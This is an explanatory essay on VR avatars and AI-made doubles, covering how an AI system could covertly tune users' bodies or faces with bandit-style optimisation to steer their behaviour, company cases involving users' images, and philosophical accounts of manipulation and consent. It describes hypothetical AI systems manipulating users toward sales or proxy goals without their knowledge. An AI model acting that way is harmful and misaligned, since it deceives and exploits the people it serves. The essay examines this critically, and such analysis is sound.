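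More importantly, the table shows that people identified more with a copy of themselves that they could not control than with a stranger's body that they could. This may help reconcile the exercise experiments with Yee and Bailenson's mirror experiment, in which an attractive avatar affected people who controlled it but not people who watched a recording. Perhaps people can see a figure as themselves if they control it or if it looks like them, and the recording met neither condition. If so, an operator with a good copy of someone's face and voice could influence them without tracking their movements. However, Guo and colleagues measured feelings and attention, not whether anyone copied the avatar.

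Their result on body ownership is hard to trust. The average score was between 3.98 and 4.09 in all four versions, almost exactly the middle of the scale, although many other studies have found that control and likeness both affect ownership. The questionnaire mixed statements such as "the virtual body was my body" with others that meant the opposite. If the team averaged the answers without first reversing the scores for the negative statements, the two kinds would cancel out and produce averages like these.

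Some participants found the experience unpleasant. One described the lifelike avatar as "a copy or clone of me" and felt they were clashing with it. Another found it strange to hear their own voice saying artificial things, because the avatar spoke from a script even when the user controlled its body.

### A voice that finishes your argument

*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, a VR prototype that continues its user's speech. A virtual character asks a moral question and the user answers aloud. Software transcribes the answer, and a language model repeats, edits or extends it. The user's avatar then speaks the result, either in a clone of the user's voice or in a robotic one. The user controls the avatar's arms but watches it from outside, so ProxyMe is partly an avatar and partly a double.

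Zhang and colleagues suggest that an avatar that speaks for its user could help people who struggle with public speaking, let users try out a more assertive style, or give people in therapy some distance from painful statements. They also propose an experiment in which the avatar would repeat what the user said, improve on it, or argue for the opposite conclusion. Participants would then rate how much they felt in control of the words and responsible for them.

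Zhang and colleagues have not run this experiment. They measured only their system's speed and report no data from users. Over 200 runs, the system took an average of 11.6 seconds to respond, including 7.5 seconds to generate the voice. That is a long pause in a conversation, but it is unlikely to remain an obstacle, since CyberSelf replies in about three seconds.

This work doesn't show whether people would accept a reversed argument as their own, but there are some reasons to think they might accept smaller changes. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Banakou and Slater in which people felt agency over words that their virtual body had spoken without them, although this did not change how they behaved in reality. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes mistake a language model's output for their own beliefs, and AI-generated content for their own work. It would be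 easy to mistake an improved version of your argument for your own, but a reversed one should be much easier to notice, at least if you remember what you said. A gradual shift over many conversations might be harder to catch than either, and the proposed experiment would not test it. Losing track of which words were theirs could harm people even if they liked the result.

### How this compares with the evidence on controlled avatars

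There is less evidence on doubles than on avatars that people control. Dozens of experiments have assigned people avatars to control, enough for two meta-analyses and an estimate of publication bias. The evidence that doubles change people comes from a handful of studies that measured different outcomes, and Bailenson is an author of the main early ones on exercise, brands, saving and children's memory. Small samples are a problem here too. In the marching experiment, only a difference of about d = 0.55 or more would have been statistically significant, so the published d of 0.7 is probably too high.

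The early experiments with doubles are in one respect better designed than many on the Proteus effect. Tall and short avatars, or avatars in doctors' coats and Klan robes, differ both in what they suggest and in how easily users identify with them. Fox and Bailenson's second experiment changed only the face and kept the body and its behaviour the same, so the cause of the difference in results is easier to identify.

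Research on doubles also provides more direct evidence about AI, because He and colleagues, the CyberSelf team and the Future You team all tested representations that AI had helped to produce. But in all three studies, people decided the double's purpose. In the study by He and colleagues, participants chose their own ideal build, and the researchers picked the clips at random. None of these systems tuned the double to the user's measured behaviour.

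## How could an AI system choose and tune a user's representation?

An AI system could tune a user's representation the way websites have long tuned their pages. Websites show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that sells more. The AI system would instead generate and test versions of the user's own body or face.

### Picking the variant that works

The system records how a user behaves, generates variants of the avatar, shows one of them and measures the objective. If the result is good, it shows similar variants more often. At each round it is trying to solve

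v* = the variant v that maximises E[Y | v, x]

where x is what the system knows about the user, Y is the objective, and E[Y | v, x] is the average value of Y to expect if that user gets variant v. Suppose the system predicts that a woman will exercise for 28 minutes with her current avatar, 31 with a slightly more muscular one and 26 with a very muscular one. It shows her the second.

Predicting how a user would behave with each avatar is difficult because she uses only one at a time, so nobody observes what she would have done with the others. The system therefore has to show some variants that it doesn't currently rate highest, to collect data on them. Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem, after the gambler who must work out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best while still putting money into them.

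Headsets supply a lot of movement data for x. In a 2026 viewpoint article, *How do brands exploit behavioural data in virtual spaces*, Nyagadza, Bashar and colleagues argue that brands can now respond to people immediately, for example by offering a discount when someone's movements suggest hesitation. They list "avatar-based targeting" as a means of influence, but they don't test it.

The choice of Y decides whom the system serves. Take an invented exercise app that also sells coaching, with two avatars and these average results:

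| Avatar | Minutes of exercise per session | Users who buy coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly fitter than the user | 31 | 2.0% |
| Idealised body | 27 | 2.6% |

The system picks the first avatar if its objective is exercise and the second if its objective is sales. Perhaps the idealised body sells more coaching because it makes people feel out of shape, as the six-pack avatars may have done to the women in the Taiwanese workout experiment. Nobody at the company has to plan this or even know about it, because the system would record only that one set of body measurements led to more sales.

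A well-meaning objective can also go wrong, because the system maximises a measurement rather than what the operator cares about. Minutes of movement are a reasonable proxy for health, but a system that maximises them could choose an avatar that persuades someone to keep exercising on an injured knee.

### A small gain over many users

An effect far too small to detect in a laboratory could still be worth money. In the earlier example of a virtual shop, 10% of users buy, and the inclination to buy follows a bell curve. Suppose that everyone above a certain point on the curve buys, and that a new avatar raises everyone's inclination by only d = 0.05, which is half the earlier shift and less than a seventh of the average laboratory effect after correction for publication bias.

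Buyers are the top 10% of a bell curve, which starts 1.282 standard deviations above the average. After the shift of 0.05 standard deviations, everyone who was at least 1.232 above the old average buys. That is 10.9% of users, or about 9,000 more buyers among a million users.

To have an 80% chance of detecting such a shift at the usual 5% threshold, a test with two groups needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.85 / 0.0025 ≈ 6,300

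people in each. The largest of the 46 experiments in the first meta-analysis of the Proteus effect had 298 participants altogether. The 6,300 is also optimistic, because it assumes that the operator can measure inclination on a continuous scale. If the only record is whether each person bought something, each person provides less information and the test needs about 18,000 per group. A platform with a million users can still run it on under 4% of them.

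Tuning an avatar to one person is much harder. If that person's behaviour varied from visit to visit as much as behaviour varies between people, the system would need about 6,300 visits with each of two avatars to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations. At one visit a day, this would take 34 years. A shift of 0.5 would need only about 63 visits with each avatar, or four months in total. So a system could learn a person's large reactions from that person alone, but to predict small ones it would have to pool data from many users, find those with similar records and assume that this person will respond as they did. Nobody knows how good that assumption is for avatars.

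### Why the gain might be nothing

The 0.05 is made up, and the true figure could be zero or negative, partly because an avatar may make some people more inclined to buy and others less. Suppose a new avatar raises the inclination to buy by 0.05 in half of users and lowers it by 0.05 in the rest. Giving it to everyone would barely change the number of buyers. If the system could predict each user's response perfectly, it would give the avatar only to the first half and gain about 4,500 buyers per million. If it guessed right 60% of the time, the gain would be about 1,000. Personalisation has a large effect only when the predictions are good, and the laboratory studies offer little to base them on.

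There is some evidence that people differ in what they want from an avatar. Mikhailova et al. (2026) found in *Myself Reimagined* that younger adults focused more on appearance and customisation, while older adults cared more about warmth and approachability. These findings are about preferences, though, and an avatar that someone likes may not change what they do.

Testing many variants will also make chance differences look like real effects. If a system tests 20 avatars that have no effect on 100 users each, the one with the best result will appear, by chance, about 0.19 standard deviations better than average, nearly four times the effect assumed above. Larger groups and repeat tests correct this error, but groups shrink as the system divides its users more finely.

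In the four-week study of exercise videos by He and colleagues, improvement slowed after about two weeks as people got used to seeing their doubles. An operator that tested an avatar for only a week could mistake a brief reaction to novelty for a lasting one. To renew the reaction, the operator could keep changing the avatar, but it may then stop feeling like the user's own.

Finally, users may reject the avatar and leave. In the worked example, sales would fall back to their old level if about 8% of users left, assuming they were typical buyers. A subtle change probably wouldn't drive away that many, but an obvious one might, and fewer departures would be enough if the best customers were the ones leaving. The sales lost when people leave in the first month also stay lost after the novelty gain has faded among those who remain.

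### Changing what other people see

All of this assumes that users respond to their own avatars. An operator could also change how a user's avatar looks to everyone else without changing how it looks to the user.

Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2004) named the idea in *Transformed Social Interaction*. Software draws each person's movements for the others, so it can alter what that person appears to do. For example, person A may look at person B while B sees A look away. The researchers also imagined blending a little of each listener's face into a leader's, so that every listener saw a leader who resembled them. They described changes to what people can perceive, such as a private meter showing a teacher how long they have looked at each student, and changes to the setting, such as a different seating plan for each person.

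Much of this was speculation in 2004, but researchers have since tested parts of it. In face-to-face conversation, a speaker can look at only one listener at a time. In *Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments* (Bailenson, Beall and colleagues, 2005), a presenter read a persuasive passage to two people at once while software made the presenter appear to each listener to be looking only at them. Women agreed with the message more with this gaze than with other kinds. The abstract reports no such effect for men.

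Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test of blended faces in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, morphing pictures of political candidates with the faces of more than 1,000 American voters. Across three studies, people's evaluations of a candidate depended partly on how much of their own face was in the candidate's. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?* points out that the effects were not always large, and quotes the paper's description of them as "moderate but consistent". Still, the researchers influenced people with images made individually from each viewer's own face, and they needed only the morphing software of the 2000s.

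Copying gestures is a less dependable method. In *Digital chameleons* (2005), a virtual agent that copied people's head movements four seconds later was more persuasive than one that used another participant's recorded movements. But Liu, Sun and colleagues note in a 2026 workshop paper, *Extended Applications of Augmented Social Influence Through Imposed Synchrony*, that later studies have not consistently found this benefit, and that people trust the agent less if they notice the copying.

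People often don't notice when a virtual figure copies their movements. The 2004 paper includes a pilot study in which 41 students sat in a virtual room with two figures. Another person controlled one, and the other repeated the student's head movements after a delay. The students knew that one figure was copying them, but they picked out the human only 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The trials lasted 16 or 32 seconds and allowed no speech, so mimicry might be easier to detect in a longer conversation, though most people in a conversation aren't looking for it.

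### Altered smiles on a first date

The clearest evidence that hidden changes to people's faces can affect how they get on comes from live video. For *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (2024), Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues recruited 31 single people in their twenties for 60 four-minute video speed dates. Software tracked both faces and reshaped them slightly, so that each person seemed to smile more or less than they really did. On some dates it raised both smiles or lowered both, and on others it raised one and lowered the other. Each person saw only their partner's altered face. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, participants showed no sign of having noticed the changes.

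People thought their date liked them more when the software had increased the date's smile. Whether they wanted to see that person again depended on how the software had changed both people's smiles. They were most attracted when it increased both, significantly more than when it increased one and decreased the other (d above 0.55). They also thought the conversation was better when it decreased both smiles than when the changes were mismatched.

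The paper's title is a little too general. The paper reports a significant gain in attraction when both people seemed to smile more, but not when both seemed to smile less, even though their expressions were also aligned. Brightening only one face was not enough. If a dating service had brightened only its paying customers' faces while their partners still looked glum, it might not have helped those customers and might even have hurt their chances.

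The most important finding for avatars is that altering someone's face affected their own experience of the date, even though they couldn't see the alteration. The effect must have come through the partner, who saw a warmer or cooler face and presumably behaved differently, rather than through the Proteus effect. Arias-Sarah and colleagues don't know exactly how this happened. They found no evidence that people copied the artificial smiles. Men's voices changed in resonance when they spoke to women whose smiles the software had increased, but women's voices showed no matching change.

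The study had 31 participants, all young and heterosexual, and measured four outcomes with many comparisons, so the exact pattern may not hold in a larger study. Participants also gave their ratings right after four-minute conversations, so the ratings don't show whether anyone went on a second date. But the experimenters assigned the smiles, which makes it hard to attribute the differences to friendlier people having friendlier dates.

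The software was simple by current standards. It shifted each smile by a fixed amount that an experimenter set at the start, and it did not learn from the conversation. A commercial service could measure how long people kept talking and adjust the shift for each pair, though the study did not test this. Arias-Sarah and colleagues describe covertly controlling how other people perceive each other as the most dystopian use of such filters.

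### When one person's movements leak into another's avatar

Software can do the same with movement. In a VR study of 42 people in pairs, Liu, Sun and colleagues secretly made one person in each pair the leader and the other the follower. The pairs introduced themselves, debated and negotiated over money. The software blended some of the leader's movements into the follower's avatar, at a ratio of 0.3, so when the leader gestured, the follower's virtual hands moved slightly in the same way.

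Leaders spoke for 56.2% of the time in the debate and contributed significantly more ideas. They also saw their partners as more submissive than their partners saw them. Nobody detected the manipulation. Roles were assigned at random, so talkative people were no more likely to be made leaders, but with 21 pairs, a few lopsided conversations could affect the results considerably.

This experiment uses both channels at once, because the leader sees a partner who seems to go along with them while the follower has an avatar that doesn't quite match their movements. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved their real hands to follow an avatar's hand that drifted up to 30 degrees off course, and slowed down to match an avatar that software had slowed. So an operator could tune how an avatar moves as well as how it looks.

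The same paper describes a study in which Koseki and others blended partners' movements at 25% during exercises and reaching tasks. People didn't notice the blending either, but they felt no significant increase in closeness or trust. The Cornell team has dropped the part of its system that moved the follower's avatar towards or away from the leader, because it could cause motion sickness.

### What researchers had built by 2026

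As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an AI system that tunes avatars to steer their users. The altered smiles and gestures followed fixed settings, and nobody tuned the AI-made doubles described earlier. Platforms may have run their own tests. They constantly compare versions of their products and have little reason to publish the results.

Researchers have proposed several parts of such a system. A 2026 framework called synthetic embodiment divides identity into settings, including skin and facial features, age, gender presentation and cultural markers, which an experimenter can adjust separately when asking an AI image generator for an avatar. In the framework's proposed model, these cues affect how strongly people feel embodied, then which social group they see the avatar as belonging to, and finally outcomes such as bias and cooperation. Its developers turned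 some settings into written prompts and produced preliminary avatars with several AI systems. They say this demonstrates the first step and provides no evidence for the model.

The aim is to improve experiments. If researchers can vary an avatar's race and clothing separately, they can avoid the confound in the drumming study, where the dark-skinned avatar was also the casually dressed one. But a system that tunes avatars would need the same controls, and its operator could use them for purposes other than research.

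In *Who Is There With Me?*, Zhang, Nam and Kim propose an avatar that stands in for its user while they are away. Its profile would combine signals that a headset could use to check the user's identity, such as gaze and the timing of gestures, with tone and vocabulary from their personal writing and past conversations. The profile would confirm who is wearing the headset, and make the avatar move and talk like that person when colleagues in another time zone meet it. Zhang and colleagues have not built the system. They recommend processing the data on the user's own device, and letting users review the parts of the profile they wrote, partly because an avatar that retells someone's life could alter how they remember it.

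Once such a profile exists, software could deliberately depart from it to make the absent user seem a little more agreeable than they are. This is an inference from the design, but Zhang and colleagues propose an avatar that people can trust to represent the user faithfully.

### What companies already do with users' faces

Companies have gone further than researchers in one way, by altering or generating images of real users who hadn't specifically asked for it. The reported cases involve default settings, personalised themes and advertising, and in none of them is a company reported to have adjusted someone's image according to how that person behaved.

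The dating app Tinder has gone from suggesting profile photos to editing them. In 2024 it rolled out a tool that searched users' camera rolls and proposed photos for their profiles. Tinder told users that they were "ultimately responsible" for what they uploaded, according to Fortune (2024). The help page for a later tool, *Photo Enhance*, says it automatically improves an eligible profile photo and lets users restore the original. The company says the aim is a clearer, better-lit picture and "not to make you look different".

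Some Tinder users complained about how the app's AI enhancement changed their photos. In Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly 'Fix' Your Photos*, the writer found the enhancement already switched on for one photo and would have taken the result for a fake on anyone else's profile. Another user, Jeni Rubin, said of her edited picture, "Those are not my teeth." Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues* reports that Tinder then paused the rollout. *When AI Tries to Improve Us* mentions users who reportedly deleted their profiles. By August 2026, Foley (2026) was covering similar complaints about other platforms in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images*.

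The episode is the best real example of users rejecting a change to their own image, though a profile photo isn't a virtual body, and most of its effect would come through the people who see it. The episode also suggests that an operator would meet less resistance to subtler changes. People complained about new teeth they could see, but they wouldn't complain about a change too small to notice, even if it had an effect.

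The messaging app Snapchat has a feature called My Selfie that generates AI pictures of users from their own photos. Under the terms quoted in PetaPixel's *Snapchat Can Use Images of Your Face in Ads* (2024), people who use it agree that their likeness may appear in personalised ads "visible only to you". Users can switch this off, but 404 Media's *Snapchat Reserves the Right to Use AI-Generated Images of Your Face* found it on by default. It is unclear whether Snapchat had run such ads by then. A spokesperson quoted in Malwarebytes' *Snapchat wants to put your AI-generated face in its ads* (2024) said the terms reserved the option for the future, whereas PetaPixel mentions a Reddit user whose likeness had apparently already appeared in an ad.

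Snapchat also sells an ad format that users knowingly take part in. In its announcement, carried in Mumbrella's *Snapchat announces AI-powered brand experiences tool, Sponsored AI Lenses*, the company promises advertisers "high engagement" from AI images with the user at the centre. The Keyword's *Snapchat introduces Sponsored AI Lenses for immersive branded experiences* gives two early examples. Tinder let people generate a picture of their "2025 Dating Vibe", and Uber put them into a Thanksgiving scene. Virtual try-on, which shows clothes or make-up on a shopper's own picture, is similar because the shopper asks for it and knows its purpose.

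These products resemble the advertisements in the self-endorsing experiments, but whether those results carry over to AI-generated ads remains to be shown.

Meta, which owns Instagram, came closest to showing people AI-generated doubles of themselves without being asked. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* describes a test in which Instagram put AI-generated pictures of users in their own feeds. One man saw himself pictured in an endless maze of mirrors. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Has Started Showing AI-Generated Pictures of Users* (2025), he had earlier used Meta's AI to edit a selfie, and he thought the pictures were targeted ads. Meta told Business Insider that the feature made images only of people who had added photos of themselves and accepted its terms. The company had previously said that AI content in feeds could be based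 on a user's interests or current trends.

That is personalisation, since the system picks a theme to suit the user. It would become tuning if the system also tracked which pictures kept the user scrolling and made more like them. Social media feeds already rank ordinary posts by such signals, so this would be a small technical step, but the reports don't say that Meta has done it. For its separate AI app, Meta's *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you* promises to create images of users only when they ask.

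In July 2026 Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, let anyone make pictures of another person by naming that person's public Instagram account. The setting was on by default, and TechSpot reported that people would get no notice when someone used their photos. Meta removed the feature after three days and conceded that it had "missed the mark", according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. Meta kept the generator itself, and MediaPost's *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite* (2026) reported that same week that Meta would soon add it to Advantage+, its software for automating advertisements.

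## When is tuning someone's avatar manipulation, and can consent make it acceptable?

The Tinder users who complained about their new teeth could see what the company had done, but someone whose avatar is three centimetres taller than it was yesterday probably won't notice. If the change affects what they do, has the company manipulated them? Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither force nor honest argument, but they disagree about which of the many influences in between count as manipulation.

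Four invented cases make it easier to compare their answers. In all four, the avatar is assumed to affect behaviour, which is an inference from experiments with avatars designed by people rather than AI.

- A woman asks her fitness app for an avatar that looks like her after a year of training, because she hopes it will get her to exercise more. The app makes one, then keeps adjusting how muscular it is according to how long she exercises.
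- A games company learns that players with slightly taller avatars play for longer. It makes everyone's avatar a little taller and doesn't mention it.
- An online clothes shop shows customers pictures of themselves wearing its jackets, without their having asked.
- An employer holds pay talks in VR. Its software makes the employee look shorter, both in her own virtual mirror and to the manager across the table, and neither of them knows.

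### Influence that people can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". They contrast it with persuasion, which openly offers people reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. People who have been manipulated don't fully understand why they acted as they did, unlike people who give in to a threat.

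Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you, they are tempting you, but you can see what they are doing and decide how to respond. Now suppose other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues think only the second group has manipulated you, even though you made the better choice by your own standards.

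Nobody knows everything that influences them, which makes it hard to say when an influence is hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues think not, because people can work out roughly why the pictures are there. An influence counts as hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. The pictures would do this if the alcohol industry had paid for them in order to turn smokers into drinkers.

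This test works well for avatars. A player with a tall hero assumes, without needing to know any psychology, that an artist thought the height looked good. If the company chose the height because it keeps players logged in longer, that assumption is false.

Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation has to succeed. If the taller avatar makes no difference to a player, the company has only tried to manipulate that player. Oddly, this means that when effects are small, it can be impossible to tell who was manipulated. In the earlier virtual shop example, the company would have manipulated about 9,000 people in every million into buying something, but even the buyers couldn't tell whether they were among them.

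They avoid such problems by judging practices instead, calling a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. An operator could then be at fault even if nobody had identified its victims. It might argue that the evidence for the Proteus effect is too weak to create that expectation, but this defence would fail once its own tests had shown that the avatars worked.

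### Influence that damages reasoning

Other philosophers think manipulation is a problem because of what it does to people's reasoning, whether or not they notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes how hard it is to define manipulation this way. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and nagging don't count, because people do think about them. If every non-rational influence counts, then so does dressing up for a job interview, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what someone is like day to day.

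More promising accounts of manipulation focus on influences that make people reason worse. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation.

Whether a taller avatar is manipulative in this sense depends partly on why it works. If self-perception theory is right, the player infers that they are confident from a height they don't have, and an operator who relies on that bad inference is exploiting a mistake. If the effect comes from priming instead, the avatar makes some ideas come to mind more easily, and it is less obvious that anything has gone wrong.

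A taller avatar might even correct a user's mistaken view of her own abilities. A skilled negotiator, for example, might undersell herself because she is short and people have always talked over her. If an operator made her avatar taller to correct this without telling her, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, while Noggle's account suggests it isn't.

### Influence that ignores people's reasons

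In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation is often hidden but doesn't have to be. In one example, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She is an expert in this kind of targeting and knows that the advertisers want her money, but the advertisements still make her doubt her decision not to have children. In another example, an office worker openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink in order to beat them to a promotion.

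Suppose a rival seeks out a colleague's weakness for alcohol and openly offers them a glass of wine. Susser et al. deny that this is manipulation. In their view, it is coercion if the colleague can't resist, and if the colleague can resist, they simply act on a bad reason. But offering someone a glass of wine is an odd sort of coercion, and "acting on a bad reason" leaves out that the rival looked for the colleague's weakness and used it. Klenk's view that open temptation can be manipulation is more convincing.

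Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it occurs depends on the victim. Under this definition, a car dealer hasn't manipulated a customer who sees through his flattery, so the obvious policy is to educate customers instead of restraining dealers. Education has some value, and *Uncovering manipulation techniques in Virtual Reality* (Huisman and Venkatraj, 2025) describes a VR demonstration designed to make people aware of touch-based sales tricks. But users would have to be unusually vigilant to notice three extra centimetres on an avatar.

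Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for it. This is still manipulation even if the person has excellent reasons and the manipulator cares a great deal about that person. Parents can therefore manipulate small children, and well-meaning officials can manipulate citizens. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

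A system that tunes avatars comes close to meeting this definition by design. It calculates how much each variant is likely to advance the objective, not whether the variant gives the user a reason to do anything. A realistic picture of what a year of training could achieve might give the woman with the fitness app a reason to train, but the system would switch to an impossible body if that kept her going for two minutes longer.

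Software also complicates intent. Susser and colleagues think that influence is manipulative only if someone intends it to be hidden. But if an algorithm tries thousands of bodies and keeps the ones that prolong play, perhaps nobody at the company knows that height affects how long people play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers could drop the requirement of intent, deny that this is manipulation, or call it manipulation in a looser sense. They could also hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. This last option makes the most sense for tuning, because otherwise a company could escape blame by never checking what its software had learned.

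### Where the accounts disagree

What happens in the game and the pay talk is wrong according to all three accounts. The accounts differ on the fitness app and the shop, where users can see much of what is going on.

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it make reasoning worse? | Is the operator indifferent to people's reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitter self, on request | The body isn't, but the later adjustments are | Probably not, since she thought about it and chose it | Yes, if the app adjusts the body only to raise her minutes |
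| Taller avatars in a game | Yes | Yes, if people play for longer than they would on reflection | Yes |
| Customers pictured in a shop's jackets | No, if the pictures are accurate | Perhaps, if people like the brand more for no good reason | Yes, if the shop just keeps whichever pictures sell |
| Employee made shorter in a pay talk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Klenk's definition seems too broad for the fitness app. Putting an alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom doesn't give you a reason to get up either, but it would be strange to say that you had manipulated yourself, or that a friend who moved the clock at your request had manipulated you. Klenk does mention that consent can affect whether manipulation takes place, but the definition doesn't include a condition about consent. If the woman has a grievance, it is about the adjustments. She asked to see herself after a year of training, but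 the app may be showing her whatever body keeps her on the treadmill.

The shop is harder to judge. An accurate picture shows customers how a jacket would look on them, which is a good basis for deciding whether to buy it. But in the self-endorsing experiments, people liked unfamiliar brands more after seeing themselves with them, though they had learned nothing about the products' quality. Customers could be affected this way even if they know they are looking at an advertisement. If the shop also makes them look a few kilos slimmer, it is much more clearly manipulating them, because it gives them a false belief about how the jacket would look.

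In the pay talk, the software influences two people. The employee may ask for less because she feels small, and the manager may offer less because she looks small. In an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but the rules oblige her to admit him. If the software changed only what the manager saw, the employee would be in much the same position as the psychiatrist. She would lose money without anyone interfering with her reasoning, so we would miss the harm to her if we looked only for damage to her reasoning.

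The manager might well not notice. *Where extended reality and AI may take us* (Oliva, Wiesing and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel discussion held in VR and shown on a screen to the audience of a VR conference. After 15 minutes, two panellists swapped avatars and imitated each other. About 40 of the 100 people who answered a survey afterwards had not noticed. The moderator made the swap harder to spot by using the names that matched the avatars, and an audience pays less attention to any one person than a manager does in a pay talk. But a change of three centimetres is also much smaller than a swap between two people.

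Anne Barnhill, another philosopher discussed in the encyclopedia entry, suggests that for practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can pick out the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. With tuned avatars, secrecy and indifference are both problems. Telling users about the tuning addresses the secrecy, but not the indifference of a system that would show people anything to raise sales. Only changing the system's objective or limiting what it may show can fix that.

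### Every avatar has to have some height

An operator might reply that it can't avoid influencing people, because an avatar has to be some height, and if height affects behaviour, any choice will have an effect. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options or changing the incentives much, often make the same argument. A doctor has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level.

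The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the example of a man riding a packed underground train to a job interview. Everyone is bumping into everyone else, and he takes advantage of this to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The rival was certain to get bumped by somebody, but that doesn't excuse the shove. Similarly, the fact that some accidental influence is unavoidable doesn't entitle anyone to influence people on purpose.

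This answers the excuse but doesn't tell the operator what height to choose. It could copy the user's real height, let the user decide, give everyone the same height or pick one at random. None of these options is neutral. Copying real heights, for instance, carries over whatever advantage tall people already have. But none of them involves choosing a height to influence what the user does. A reasonable test is whether the operator would have made the same choice if height had no effect on its objective.

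The test is harder to apply to ordinary game design. Artists have always made heroes tall and good-looking because players like them that way, which helps sell games. But players can judge for themselves whether they enjoy looking at a tall hero, and everyone gets the same one. Susser and colleagues worry more about an influence the more closely it targets an individual's weaknesses. By this standard, a tall hero for everyone is a mild influence, unlike a height calculated for one player at one in the morning, when she is about to log off.

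Once a company learns how a character's design affects players, leaving it unchanged is also a decision. Suppose an artist made the hero tall because it looked right, and the company later finds that the height keeps people playing. The company can still defend the height for the artist's original reason, but only if it would also keep a design that turned out to shorten play.

### Steering people for their own good

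A better defence of tuning is that it could help people. Most people who save too little or never exercise would like to do better, and an avatar might make that easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. It is hard to believe the friend does wrong overall. Still, it would have been better to help her without manipulation if possible, so some objection to the manipulation remains even when the benefit outweighs it.

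The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that people who have been manipulated still make their own choices, and that manipulation and deception are part of some of the best things in life, such as falling in love. She thinks a person who values autonomy wouldn't want to eliminate all manipulation and deception. That seems true of lovers, who are roughly equals and have many chances to discover each other's deceptions, but it is less convincing when a company manipulates and deceives a million people and keeps the records to itself.

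There is a similar argument about empathy. In *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement*, Rueda and Lara (2020) support using avatars to develop abilities related to empathy, as long as reason guides the empathy. Ramirez and others object that this kind of VR is manipulative because it deceives people into believing they are someone else, which is impossible. In *Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone"*, Lara and Rueda (2021) defend it as having the more modest aim of putting people in someone else's shoes. They seem to be right about the deception, since people in headsets know that the body isn't really theirs. But people can know this without knowing why someone gave them that body.

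Madary and Metzinger (2016), in *Real Virtuality*, consider whether governments might use VR to make the public save more or become less prejudiced, as a new kind of public service announcement. They think this could violate the autonomy of people who hadn't wanted to change in those ways. They also believe people should have as much freedom as possible to choose their own states of mind. Both views support tuning the avatar of the woman with the fitness app, who asked for help, and count against doing the same to users who didn't.

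Secretly adjusting avatars to help people also has a practical weakness, because the operator has to know what will help each person. A system that recorded only minutes of exercise would not detect that an avatar with a six-pack had lowered a woman's confidence, as seemed to happen in the Taiwanese workout experiment. The user might already know that muscular bodies make her feel worse, so asking her would make the help more likely to work.

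### What a user would have to know

Madary and Metzinger base their case for consent on how easily surroundings affect people without their realising it. In VR, whoever builds the virtual world controls everything around the user, including the other people, and can change it quickly. VR can also alter what a person currently experiences as "me", which they call the unit of identification. They conclude that VR allows especially powerful forms of manipulation.

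"Especially powerful" goes beyond the evidence. The claim relies on studies such as the 2007 avatar experiments and the 2013 experiment on racial bias, whose effects are probably smaller than the published figures. But consent would matter even if the effects were modest, because people can't allow for a change in their behaviour that they don't notice unless someone tells them a session could cause it. The participants in the 2007 experiments didn't guess what the researchers were varying.

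Madary and Metzinger accept that researchers should tell participants in experiments that VR can have lasting effects on behaviour, but needn't tell them which effect the study is looking for, because that might spoil the result. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where an ethics committee has usually approved the plan and the study comes to an end, but not for a company that tunes avatars, because its users need to know what effect the company wants. Someone might gladly accept changes meant to make her exercise but refuse the same changes if they are meant to sell her coaching.

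An honest notice for the fitness app could be short: "We sometimes change your avatar's build to see which version keeps you exercising longest. Only you can see the changes. You can pick one version and keep it." Most people could read that in ten seconds and know what they were agreeing to.

The notice "We personalise your avatar" would not serve the same purpose, because most people would take it to mean that the company is fitting the avatar to their tastes. Tuning uses the avatar to steer their behaviour towards the company's objective. By the standard Susser and colleagues apply to cigarette warnings, the notice would encourage a false assumption about why the avatar looks as it does.

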